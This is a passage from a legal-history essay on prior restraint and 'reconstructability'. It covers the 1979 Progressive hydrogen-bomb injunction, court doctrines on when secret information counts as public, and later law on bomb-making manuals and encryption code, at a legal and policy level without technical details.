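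The defendants had also said that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren replied that this might be true but that time could be very important, citing Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War. A government witness had sworn that the existing thermonuclear powers took between two and nine years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Warren did not estimate how much lead time the injunction would protect, and found only that the article "could materially reduce" the time for some countries.

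Finally, he observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about twenty-six years after the first American test. He implied that more countries would have built one if the information were easy to get. That inference is doubtful, because a country may know how to build a weapon and decide it doesn't want one.

The judge was also not persuaded that readers needed the eleven lines. He found "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy, and thought the article would damage the magazine's own cause of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

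### The disparity of risk

Warren knew he might be wrong, so he compared the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, in what he believed was the first restraint of its kind in the country's history, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

He called this a "disparity of risk", which depended on whether anyone could undo the damage. People can overthrow a dictator or repeal a bad law, and a higher court can correct a judge's error, but nobody can bring back the dead. People also have to be alive to enjoy free speech. He concluded that publishing the technical passages was like publishing troop movements in wartime, the exception the Supreme Court had described in Near.

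The judge described the harm more strongly in his formal findings than in his opinion. In the opinion of 26 March, he wrote that the article "could possibly" help a medium-size nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster. In the findings, dated 28 March, he wrote that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" because it would help other countries build the weapon sooner. This wording comes from Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case. The affidavits had warned of an increased risk, which is less certain than the harm Stewart described.

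Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case partly because the Papers contained history that was between three and twenty years old. He also said the government had given no cogent reason why they affected national security, beyond possible embarrassment. The second claim was unfair to the government's case in 1971, since even Justice White, who voted against the government, expected publication to do substantial damage.

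Warren thought the most important difference from the Pentagon Papers case was that the government could now rely on the Atomic Energy Act. The Act covers people who "communicate" Restricted Data. James Goodale, the New York Times's general counsel in 1971, argued in the New York Law Journal that national security statutes typically distinguish "communicate" from "publish", and that the government had lost when it tried to equate the two in the Pentagon Papers case. Warren decided that communicating included publishing in a magazine. He added that he would have granted the injunction even without the statute.

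Before issuing the order, Warren took the advice of the Federation of American Scientists and gave the parties one last chance to settle. The Federation had complained about the treatment of Bethe in 1950, but it now urged The Progressive to recognise the damage its article could do. Warren offered to appoint five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They did not reach an agreement, and he issued the order.

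### Bethe and Kidder argue in private

A week later Kidder wrote to Bethe because he believed officials had not shown Bethe all the evidence. They exchanged ten letters by the end of the summer. Morland (2002) published them in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* after the government had declassified the secret ones. Neither side in the case had submitted the letters to the court, although Kidder and Bethe discussed the availability argument in them more carefully than most witnesses did in their affidavits.

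Kidder sent Bethe a small collection of open articles. Bethe went through them one at a time and found that none gave the secret away. He wrote that a foreigner who put two of them together "might possibly get the idea" but would have to be very astute, and that the most creative scientists do not usually read very much. Kidder answered that a government serious about hydrogen bombs would have a competent team search the literature systematically. He put the chance that such a team would miss the articles, or fail to deduce the secret from them, at nil.

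Bethe agreed that the source of their disagreement was whether to consider the articles separately or together. He also accepted that some governments would probably set up a competent team, but not that every country capable of building an atomic bomb was interested in going further. He worried that an easy route to the hydrogen bomb might tempt a government that had previously decided against nuclear weapons altogether. This kind of uplift differs from the one Warren described because it works by changing what a country wants.

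The countries Bethe had in mind were South Africa and Argentina, and to a lesser degree India and Brazil. They had competent scientists who, he thought, might not be quite good enough to find the main idea unaided, and Morland would be serving it to them "on a platter". He thought West Germany and Japan might well find it on their own, but they had clearly decided not to build even atomic bombs. This undercuts Warren's point about the five countries, although the two men were on the same side. Bethe also denied that foreign spies could have repeated Morland's research, because the government would never have let a South African or an Argentine into the plants.

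Bethe's best historical evidence was France. It wanted a hydrogen bomb and had good physicists, but it did not explode one until more than eight years after its first atomic test in 1960. Kidder replied that the delay might have had other causes, and that the French had not had the open articles he was relying on, the most important of which dated from 1976.

Kidder also had a letter, unavailable to the public, that Livermore's classification officer had written in November 1977 to John Griffin, the Department of Energy's head of classification. It was Griffin who judged in 1979 that Morland's article contained Restricted Data. The officer had warned him that scientists in Germany without American clearances understood one of the central ideas, at least in a civilian setting, and that scientists in Japan and Canada probably did too. He expected public discussion of the idea within a few years.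 Bethe called the letter relevant, but said it described a slow leak, whereas Morland's article would be a blow-out.

Kidder believed that Bethe eventually conceded. In an undated handwritten note, Bethe told him that he still disagreed about the French but "On exhibits 3 and 5, you are right." The exhibits were a magazine article and the encyclopaedia entry, and Kidder took the note to mean that they had made the secret public years before. In his previous letter, however, Kidder had made the narrower points that officials would consider the encyclopaedia's figures secret under their own rules and that the magazine article referred readers to a more explicit paper. Bethe may have been agreeing only with those points.

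### The reports on the library shelves

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a Livermore report on hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified it and a second report by mistake. They removed both when they discovered the error, but by then the researcher had sent copies of the first to newspapers. The government agreed in court that the second report revealed all three concepts that government officials had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

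The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the government could not suppress what it had already released. It also presented recent articles from the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and the magazine *Fusion*, which it said gave the secret away. Warren refused on 15 June, in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

The judge held that a mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, following courts that had required an official disclosure. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had read them. He left the injunction in place because nobody had shown that it had become useless. In effect, he held this uncertainty against the publisher, even though the government is supposed to bear the burden of justifying a prior restraint.

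Warren dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as speculative. The Sentinel had only suggested the third concept, in one general sentence. He saw a marked difference between specifying the three concepts exactly and mentioning many ideas that might or might not matter. He found that only Morland had described all three accurately and in detail.

According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, officials classified this ruling and refused to let the defendants read it. The magazine appealed, but its lawyers had earlier waived the right to a quick hearing, so the injunction stayed in force through the summer. Morland and the editors learned of the waiver only from the court.

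### The Hansen letter

In April physicists at Argonne had written to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's own affidavits were confirming Morland's design. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, by MTSU's count. A copy also reached Chuck Hansen, a Californian computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, to be won by the first entrant whose design the department classified.

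In late August Hansen, who had not seen Morland's article, wrote to Senator Charles Percy. He explained his own version of the secret, with a drawing, and accused several government scientists of leaking it. He also sent copies of the letter to newspapers. The department classified the letter and got an order stopping The Daily Californian, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing it. On 16 September another newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed it in full.

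The Justice Department dropped both cases the next day. In The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, a spokesman said the department would look into criminal charges, and Erwin Knoll, The Progressive's editor, put the magazine's legal costs so far at $150,000. Morland's article appeared, unaltered, in the November issue. A year after dropping the cases, the department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

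The government's official reason for dropping the cases was that the Hansen letter had made them pointless. Other newspapers were willing to print the letter, and officials could not sue all of them in time. But the letter was a weak substitute for Morland's article. Morland thought it had obvious errors, a very crude drawing and only a vague account of the central idea. In June the government had persuaded Warren that vague accounts did not count as disclosure, and it could have tried the same argument again.

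Morland called the letter an excuse "to throw in the towel". As with secrecy orders on private inventors, the government had good reason to want an excuse, because a defeat on appeal might have ended its power to block publication entirely.

### What the case left behind

The appeal court vacated the injunction without deciding whether Warren had been right. A trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, and the order that his supported no longer stands. His opinion "continues to provide precedent", in MTSU's words, but only in the weak sense that a government lawyer can still quote it to show that one judge found the Act constitutional and accepted the disparity of risk. Committees in both houses of Congress held hearings on the affair, but Congress did not change the born secret rule.

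The lawsuit also gave Morland better information. On 21 March one of the magazine's lawyers filed a secret brief listing the three concepts he thought the government was trying to protect, and the next day Griffin replied with a corrected list. Morland read edited versions of these papers after the case ended and found that several of his ideas had been wrong. He used the papers, with the Los Alamos report and other sources that had come to light during the case, to prepare a page of corrections, which The Progressive printed a month after the article. Kidder had thought the original drawing more likely to mislead a bomb designer than to help one. If he was right, the attempt to suppress the article made the published version more useful.

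Officials had confirmed the broad outline much earlier. Kidder complained to Bethe in May that the government's unclassified affidavits had validated the article, and had told the world "with much fanfare" that someone with an undergraduate degree in economics had found the secret. Any government that lacked the secret now knew the search was worth starting. Bethe agreed that the publicity was an incentive, even if the article never appeared, but asked whether officials should therefore let anyone publish any major military secret. Kidder said they should not, provided they could prove it was both major and secret. If they were likely to lose, he thought, they would do better to let the article appear without comment.

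The spread of weapons that Warren feared has been slight. Of the four countries on Bethe's list, South Africa built a few atomic bombs and later dismantled them, while Argentina and Brazil never built any. India tested what it called a thermonuclear device in 1998, nearly two decades after the article appeared, and outside experts still dispute whether it worked as claimed. Kidder had told Bethe that a country would need a series of test explosions to get a reliable hydrogen bomb, and that the sanctions or military action these might provoke would deter it far more than ignorance of the design. The outcome fits his view, but it cannot show what would have happened in a country willing to run those risks and lacking only knowledge of the design.

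## When do courts treat information as already public?

Judge Warren kept the injunction against The Progressive in place in June 1979, following courts that had treated a secret as public only after an official disclosure. The leading decisions requiring official disclosure concern former intelligence officers, who had promised to keep secrets, and people requesting government records. Morland was an outsider who wanted to print what he had worked out, and courts have sometimes been much more generous to outsiders. Lawyers often quote a rule made for one of these groups in a case about another.

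### Outsiders who pass on open facts

The American decision most helpful to someone who compiles public material concerns Heine, whom a jury found to be working for Nazi Germany. He was born in Germany, became an American citizen in 1920 and worked abroad for Ford and then Chrysler. When he returned to the United States in 1940, Volkswagen asked him to find out what he could about the American car and aircraft industries.

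In *United States v. Heine* (1945), Judge Learned Hand described how Heine collected information about the American aircraft industry. Heine read newspapers, catalogues and technical journals, wrote to manufacturers, talked to one or two factory employees and visited the exhibits at the New York World's Fair. He condensed this into reports on how many aircraft of each kind the United States was making and where the factories were, and posted them to addresses in New York and Lima for forwarding to Germany.

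The jury convicted him of conspiring to break the Espionage Act and of conspiring to break the law requiring foreign agents to register. Hand's court, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit in New York, reversed the espionage conviction and upheld the other.

The Espionage Act covered information "relating to the national defense" that the sender had reason to believe would help a foreign nation, even a friendly one. Hand pointed out that, read literally, the Act would make it a crime to send a British subject a railway map or a book on modern physics. The Supreme Court had already suggested in Gorin v. United States (1941) that passing on reports the military had published would hardly ever be an offence. Hand saw no rational difference between facts the armed services had published and facts they had never tried to withhold. Nobody in authority had asked the aircraft makers to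 withhold information.

Hand also held that it made no difference that Heine had sorted and compressed the facts, because the Act was aimed at the information itself and not at "the act of making it more readily available for use". He did not deny that the reports saved German readers work, but he decided that this kind of help was not the "advantage" to a foreign nation that Congress had made it a crime to provide. In 1979, under a different statute, Warren gave much more weight to the work of assembling information.

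The decision protects more than library research. Heine had misled some of the people he wrote to about his motives, but Hand said that this did not make it criminal to pass on what they told him, because anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have got the same information. What Morland learned on unclassified factory tours would probably pass that test, but it is less clear whether a Los Alamos veteran's remarks about a secret component would.

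Hand was interpreting a statute in *Heine*, so Congress could still pass a law against compiling public information, and judges would then have to decide whether the First Amendment allowed it. The decision is also limited because Hand treated the armed forces' silence as consent. In *United States v. Rosenberg* (1952), Hand's court, the Second Circuit, rejected Julius and Ethel Rosenberg's appeal against their convictions for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. It read *Heine* as covering only information that the armed forces "had consented to have made public", and officials had plainly tried to keep the atomic bomb secret. On this reading, a publisher who asks officials to check a manuscript, as *The Progressive* did, risks prompting an objection that makes *Heine* harder to use.

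### People who promised to keep secrets

Victor Marchetti signed a secrecy agreement when he joined the CIA in 1955. He resigned in 1969, wrote a novel about a fictional intelligence agency, and in March 1972 offered magazines an article about his own experiences. The government obtained an injunction requiring him to submit his writing to the CIA before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth upheld most of the order, reasoning that Marchetti could have refused to sign the agreement and would then never have seen the secrets.

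The CIA had to answer within thirty days and could cut only classified information that was not already in the public domain. If classified information had become public, Haynsworth wrote, Marchetti should have "as much right as anyone else to republish it". Rumour and speculation did not count as public disclosure, and the CIA could stop someone who knew the truth from confirming them.

Marchetti then wrote a book with John Marks, who had made a similar promise to the State Department. The CIA demanded 339 cuts and settled for 168 after negotiation. The authors and their publisher sued over the remaining cuts, and the trial judge found that the government had proved only 26 of the 168 to be classified. Haynsworth (1975), in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, sent the case back because the judge had required too much proof. Knopf had meanwhile published the book with blank spaces for the cuts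 and bold type for passages the CIA had first cut and then released.

In this second opinion, Haynsworth held that only official disclosure could put the information in the public domain. He reasoned, as the AEC had in 1950, that readers believe someone in a position to know. He also worried that an official could leak a secret to a reporter and then cite the article as proof that the secret was already public. The authors had offered five magazine articles as evidence of prior publication. When asked whether he was the source for those articles, Marks invoked his right against self-incrimination five times.

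Haynsworth conceded that some facts might be so widely known, and so widely believed, that an insider's confirmation would add nothing. He thought judges would have great difficulty identifying such facts and left the job to a committee of officials from several departments, including the CIA. This is the weakest part of his opinion, because a restraint could stay in force until officials chose to lift it, even after it had stopped denying anyone help in developing a dangerous technology.

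Showing that an outsider could work out the material would not have helped the two authors. Haynsworth ruled that they could not publish classified information they had learned at work, even if they later learned it again elsewhere. He also thought courts should presume that someone as senior as Marchetti had known every important fact he had access to.

An author who breaks a promise to submit work for government review can lose the profits even when the work reveals no secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a book about the fall of Saigon that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in that lawsuit that the book contained classified information.

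Haynsworth's reasoning suits facts about spying better than it suits technical information. A reader can't easily check whether the CIA had an office in a particular city, so the claim may be useful mainly because it comes from an insider. But anyone with a computer can run a program and see whether it works, whoever wrote it. A hydrogen bomb design is closer to a fact about spying, because testing it takes a national weapons programme.

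Haynsworth did not extend his rule to outsiders. He wrote that they may republish what others have already published, because they lend it no extra credence and have not promised secrecy. A government lawyer who quotes Knopf against a magazine without this passage omits a limit on the rule.

### People who ask for records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. A requester can argue that the agency lost its exemption by previously disclosing the same information. If the argument fails, the requester doesn't get the document but can still publish everything they already have.

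The historian Alan Fitzgibbon was studying Jesús de Galíndez, a Basque exile and critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo. Galíndez disappeared in New York in 1956. Fitzgibbon asked for the CIA's files in 1974, and his lawsuit lasted from 1979 to 1990. One dispute was over the location of a CIA station. A 1975 congressional report had confirmed that the CIA was in the Dominican Republic in 1960 and 1961, and the documents Fitzgibbon wanted would have shown that it was there in 1956. The trial judge thought confirming a few earlier years could do no further harm and ordered the CIA to release the information.

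Sentelle (1990), in *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency*, reversed that order for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington. He applied a test for official acknowledgment that he credited to an earlier case, Afshar v. Department of State (1983):

1. The information requested must be as specific as the information already released.
2. It must match that information, including the period it covers.
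3. The earlier release must have been official and documented.

Fitzgibbon failed on the second point because he sought information about 1956, while the earlier disclosure concerned 1960. Sentelle reasoned that the CIA's relations with a government can change within a few years, and that the agency's director, rather than a judge, should assess the harm from disclosure. He also quoted the trial judge's description of what the documents would confirm. Readers of his opinion can therefore learn where the CIA was in 1956, even though that information does not count as officially disclosed under his rule.

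Other decisions have applied the test just as strictly. In *Frugone v. CIA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit ruled against a man who wanted the CIA to acknowledge its relationship with him. The government's personnel office had already acknowledged it, but the judges would not count a disclosure by a different agency as official. In the case that led to the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Department of State* (1993), the trial judge agreed that an ambassador's testimony to Congress had revealed some of the facts in the requested documents. He still let the department withhold the documents because they put those facts in a significantly different context.

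An agency's earlier statements can limit what it may later keep secret. The D.C. Circuit (2007) considered a request for CIA records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician murdered in 1948. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, but its director had discussed such records in testimony to Congress in the year of the murder. The court held that he had acknowledged their existence, though the agency could still argue that their contents were exempt from disclosure.

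The test makes some sense for requests, because an agency that releases a document also confirms what it says. The D.C. Circuit (1990), quoting Afshar, observed in another case that official acknowledgment of something the press had widely reported "might well be new information". But the test measures what an agency has admitted, which may be far less than a hostile reader knows, so it is a poor guide to how much an outsider's article would help that reader.

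### Confirming what everyone has read

The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in a dispute over evidence. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, says the CIA held him at a secret site in Poland in 2002 and 2003. The European Court of Human Rights had agreed and found that the CIA tortured him there. Polish prosecutors reopened an investigation, and Zubaydah sought testimony for it from two former CIA contractors who had devised the interrogation programme. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security.

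In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had reasoned that a fact must be secret before it can be a state secret. Neither the CIA nor the Polish government had ever confirmed that the CIA held Abu Zubaydah at a site in Poland, and the contractors had used code names for the places where he was held. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that an insider's confirmation would be "different in kind" from speculation by the press or even by foreign courts, because it would leave almost no doubt. He accepted the CIA director's view that foreign intelligence services would be less willing to cooperate if the United States admitted to such arrangements.

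Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. He thought the government mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, and wrote that "there is no state secret here" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2022).

Most of the harm Breyer described would come from breaking a promise to foreign partners, so it could occur even if every hostile government already knew about the site. This part of his reasoning does not apply to publishing a weapon design, which does harm by helping someone build the weapon. His point about doubt does apply when the government or an insider confirms that a published design is correct.

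The case is also weaker support for censorship than it may look, because Zubaydah wanted to compel testimony rather than to publish anything, and the Court called the question "a narrow evidentiary dispute". Breyer thought the government's cases on records requests supported his conclusion, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. There was therefore no majority for applying those cases even to courtroom evidence.

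### The mosaic argument and practical obscurity

The mosaic argument is the claim that harmless pieces of information become dangerous when assembled. Haynsworth used it in 1972 to argue that judges should not review classification, because an item that looks trivial to a judge might matter a great deal to someone who knows the context.

The Supreme Court adopted the argument in CIA v. Sims (1985). Between 1953 and 1966, the CIA paid for research on using chemical, biological and radiological materials in secret operations, under the code name MKULTRA. It refused to name the researchers, or the institutions that objected to being named. The Court let the CIA withhold even the institutions' names, because a well-informed reader might use them to identify the researchers who had worked there.

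Even public sources can form part of the mosaic. When Sentelle applied Sims to Fitzgibbon's request, he noted the Supreme Court's warning that foreign governments could learn much from knowing which public sources interested the CIA. The fact that the CIA studies a particular technical journal may therefore be secret, even though anyone can buy the journal.

The argument starts from the same premise as the reconstructability defence, that readers can join the parts, but reaches the opposite conclusion. If an agency still holds a part that readers need, it has good reason to withhold it, because readers could easily combine it with the rest. If all the parts are already in libraries, the argument can only support stopping people from putting them together, and Hand refused to read that restriction into the Espionage Act.

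The mosaic argument is also very hard to rebut. An official can't say which other pieces make an item dangerous without pointing readers towards them, which is another form of Bradbury's problem. Almost any item might be dangerous in combination with others, so a judge who accepts the argument without asking for details in private has little left to decide.

In Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1989), the Supreme Court recognised that compiling public records can also affect privacy. Journalists had asked the FBI for its criminal record file on a businessman named Charles Medico. Much of the information in such files is public, because courts and police stations keep open records of arrests and convictions. The Court still refused to order the file's release. It said that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of records that someone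 could find only by a diligent search of offices around the country, and that a single computerised summary would remove that obscurity.

The 1989 decision is the Court's clearest recognition that gathering public facts into one place can do harm that the scattered facts do not. It can be reconciled with Hand's opinion in Heine, because Hand was deciding what a citizen may be punished for sending, while the 1989 case was about whether an agency had to hand over its own file. The journalists remained free to search the courthouses and print what they found. The decision also protected a private person's reputation, and the Court did not consider whether the same reasoning could justify stopping an author from compiling technical papers. It supports the view that the effort of searching can protect people, but it is weak authority for a prior restraint.

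### How European courts treat wide circulation

Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5, wrote a memoir called Spycatcher. He was living in Australia, so the British government sued there to stop the book. In 1986 The Observer and The Guardian reported some of his allegations, and the government obtained injunctions against them in England. The book went on sale in the United States in July 1987 and became a bestseller. British travellers could legally bring copies home, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, kept the temporary injunctions in force.

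In October 1988 the Lords reversed their position and refused to make the injunctions permanent. Publication around the world had destroyed the secrecy that the injunctions were meant to protect, so reports in British newspapers would do no further damage. The Sunday Times still had to give up its profits from an extract it had printed just before the American edition appeared. Several of the judges thought that Wright, who unlike the newspapers had promised secrecy, could not have published in Britain however many copies others had sold.

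The newspapers took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 1991 that the injunctions had been acceptable until the book came out in America but violated free expression after that. Once the book was out, the government relied mainly on the need to protect MI5's reputation, keep the confidence of those who dealt with it and deter other officers from writing memoirs. The court did not think this was enough to stop newspapers from printing what anyone could read in the book. Breyer later gave great weight to the confidence of foreign partners, but he was deciding whether to compel someone to confirm information.

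Information could count as already public even when the publisher itself had circulated it. In 1987 Bluf!, a small Dutch weekly, obtained a six-year-old internal report from the country's security service. Police seized the issue containing the report before it could be distributed. The staff reprinted the issue overnight and sold copies to the holiday crowds in Amsterdam, and the authorities did not intervene. Dutch courts later ordered the issue withdrawn from circulation.

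In Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. the Netherlands (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that the withdrawal of a magazine issue containing a security service report violated free expression. Too many people had already read the report for the state to justify protecting it as a secret. The judges also doubted that the report had been sensitive enough to justify the withdrawal, because it was old and had a low secrecy marking. They observed that the state could still have prosecuted those responsible, which reduces the incentive to publish secrets before the state can intervene.

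In both cases many people already had the same text, so neither decision shows how a European court would treat information scattered across sources. A weapon design also differs from a memoir or an old office report because readers can use it to build a weapon. Withdrawing a design after a few thousand people have bought it might still keep it from someone who would not find one of those copies. The Strasbourg judges had no reason to consider this partial benefit in Bluf!, and it would be the government's best argument for distinguishing the case.

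### The rules applied to the four claims

None of these courts had to decide a case in which the only defence was that an expert could derive the content or that others would soon find it, so the last two columns are mostly inferences from the judges' reasoning.

| Rule and whom it covers | Published whole | Published in scattered parts | An expert could derive it | Others will soon find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
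| Hand in Heine: outsiders, under the Espionage Act | Works if the services released it or never tried to withhold it | Works on the same condition | Uncertain; stronger if the expert starts only from such facts | Probably no help yet |
| Haynsworth in Marchetti and Knopf: people who promised secrecy | Works only after official disclosure | Works only if official disclosures contain the information | Fails for what they learned at work | Fails |
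| Sentelle in Fitzgibbon: people requesting records | Works only if the agency officially released matching information | Fails unless the agency released the same information; the mosaic argument favours withholding the rest | Fails | Fails |
| Supreme Court in Zubaydah: people seeking evidence | Fails if confirmation could harm national security | Fails on the same condition | Fails on the same condition | Fails on the same condition |
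| Reporters Committee: people requesting files on private individuals | Undecided for a complete file already in circulation | Fails | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Spycatcher and Bluf!: European publishers | Works once circulation is wide enough | Undecided | Undecided | Probably no help until they publish |

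## How does the law treat weapon instructions and computer code?

Learned Hand refused to punish Heine for gathering open facts about American aircraft factories and making them easier to use. Heine's reports described the factories, and his readers in Germany still had to decide how to use the information. A manual on killing people is meant to be followed, and a machine can execute a computer file even if the file's owner doesn't understand it. Courts have had to decide whether such texts get the same protection as Heine's reports, and whether it matters that copies are already in circulation.

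### A manual for murder

In 1993 James Perry murdered three people, one of them a quadriplegic child. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) recounts that one victim's ex-husband had hired Perry, who prepared with a 130-page book called *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders.

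The trial judge dismissed the case. Under Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the government may not punish people for advocating crime unless they intend to cause it imminently and are likely to succeed. Perry had bought the book a year before the killings. The judge found the book "morally repugnant" but not a call to action, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed the trial judge in November 1997. It held that Brandenburg protects people who argue for crime in the abstract, and that detailed instructions for committing a crime are closer to helping the criminal. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court required that a publisher specifically intend to assist and encourage crime, and considered it irrelevant that Paladin addressed a mass audience. A publisher who only foresees that some reader may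 misuse a book would probably not be liable.

Paladin was an unusually easy defendant because, to get an early ruling on the First Amendment, it had conceded for the purposes of its motion that it intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped Perry. The court thought a jury could have inferred the intent anyway from the text and the marketing, but few publishers of technical material will be in that position. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book* notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998. Paladin and its insurer settled the following year, before a jury could decide the case, and Paladin agreed to stop selling the book. Copies of the text have circulated online since.

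The reconstructability defence has no obvious place in the law of aiding and abetting. Someone who gives a burglar a crowbar, knowing what it is for, can't escape liability by pointing out that hardware shops sell crowbars. Liability depends on what the helper did and intended, so a court can find it even if the help made little difference.

### The 1997 report and the intent requirement

After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and the Oklahoma City federal building in 1995, Congress ordered the Attorney General to study how easily people could get bomb-making instructions and whether terrorists had used them (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information*). The Department of Justice (1997) reported in April of that year on the instructions available in books, in pamphlets and on the internet, and on the use of published instructions in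 actual crimes.

The department found that anyone interested could easily obtain such instructions, including from ordinary reference books. It also found that criminals had used the published material and would go on using it, and it concluded that Congress should close a gap in the law. These findings can both be true, because material that is easy to find may still help the people who find it, and its wide availability may be why so many people do.

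The department proposed punishing distributors who intended a crime, or who knew that a particular recipient intended one. It did not recommend banning the texts, and advised that the First Amendment would seriously constrain any general prohibition on spreading truthful, lawfully obtained information, even if its use would be dangerous.

Senator Dianne Feinstein had been trying to pass a law on the subject for three years. In the debate printed in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), she complained that the Senate had twice accepted her amendment unanimously and negotiators with the House had removed it both times. Congress enacted the measure in 1999 as section 842(p) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* sets out its two offences, which cover explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass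 destruction. A person may not teach or distribute information on making or using them with the intent that someone use it in a federal crime of violence. A person also may not give the information to someone they know intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is twenty years.

The second offence requires knowledge about an identified recipient, so it hardly applies to an author who posts a text for strangers and suspects that one of them is dangerous. The "reason to believe" offence in the Atomic Energy Act requires less than knowledge.

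Under section 842(p), publishing the same text can be a crime on one website and lawful on another. In 2003 Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California, pleaded guilty to distributing bomb-making information with criminal intent, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. The material was part of a protest guide that someone else had written and his site hosted. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, put a copy of the guide on his own website to make a point about free speech, and nobody prosecuted him. The difference in treatment makes sense if the law aims to punish people who want bombings, but it looks arbitrary if the aim is to keep the guide away from readers, since Touretzky's copy was as useful to a bomber as Austin's. Because Austin pleaded guilty, no court tested whether prosecutors could have proved that he wanted bombings.

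### Britain's offence of having the information

British law goes further. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, or to possess a document containing it. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such material online. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant had a terrorist purpose.

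The House of Lords narrowed the offence in 2009, in the joined cases of R v G and R v J. The information must by its nature be meant to give practical assistance to terrorists, so a street atlas does not count, although a terrorist might well use one. Hand had made a similar point in 1945 with his railway map. If the material qualifies, the defendant needs a reasonable excuse, which the Lords interpreted strictly. They held that G, a mentally ill prisoner who said he had gathered information about explosives to provoke the prison staff, did not have one. Parliament has since specified that journalism and academic research can be reasonable excuses.

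Terence Brown ran an internet business from Portsmouth, selling discs of material he had compiled in large amounts from the web, including instructions for explosives and poisons. His motive was money, and he argued that anyone could find the same material free online. A jury convicted him in 2011, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction later that year.

The result follows fairly directly from the wording of section 58, under which guilt depends on what kind of information the defendant had and why. A document can be "of a kind" useful to terrorists even if thousands of copies exist. The statute also expressly forbids collecting such information, which rules out reasoning like Hand's. Brown's customers presumably paid him to save them the search, so his business was some evidence that the compilation added something.

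An American statute like this would almost certainly fail, because it would punish curious readers as well as bombers. It would have one advantage for officials: they would not need to prove that a text would change what anyone could do.

### The book and the disk

Computer code complicates the matter because people can read it and machines can run it. The American government first had to take a position on this over encryption, which its export rules classed as a munition.

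In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Applied Cryptography, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with encryption code printed at the back. The department said the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department said he would need a licence to export it, because the disk held each program in a separate file that a user could easily turn into working software.

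Karn sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in Karn v. Department of State. He assumed that the code was speech but held that officials were regulating what the disk could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Karn also argued that the control achieved nothing because foreigners could already get strong encryption. Richey replied that the President had judged the spread of encryption harmful and that courts should not second-guess foreign policy decisions. An appeals court sent the case back the next year, after the Commerce Department had taken over most encryption controls, and no higher court ever ruled on the distinction between book and disk.

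The distinction between code in a book and code on a disk had some basis, although people mocked it at the time. The printed code was fully public, but a reader still had to get it into a computer without mistakes. A rule that protects a secret by making copying tedious works only until one sufficiently motivated group finishes the copying. In 1997 the makers of PGP, an encryption program, exported its source code as a set of printed books, which European volunteers scanned and corrected. The organisers said that more than seventy people had put in over a thousand hours. After the volunteers posted the result, every later user could get the program without repeating that work.

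### What Bernstein and Junger decided

Two academics had more success in court than Karn. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it and discuss it with other researchers. In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

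The judges distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which a computer runs. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses and review one another's work, according to Krause's (2026) summary in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The majority expressed no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, called encryption source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

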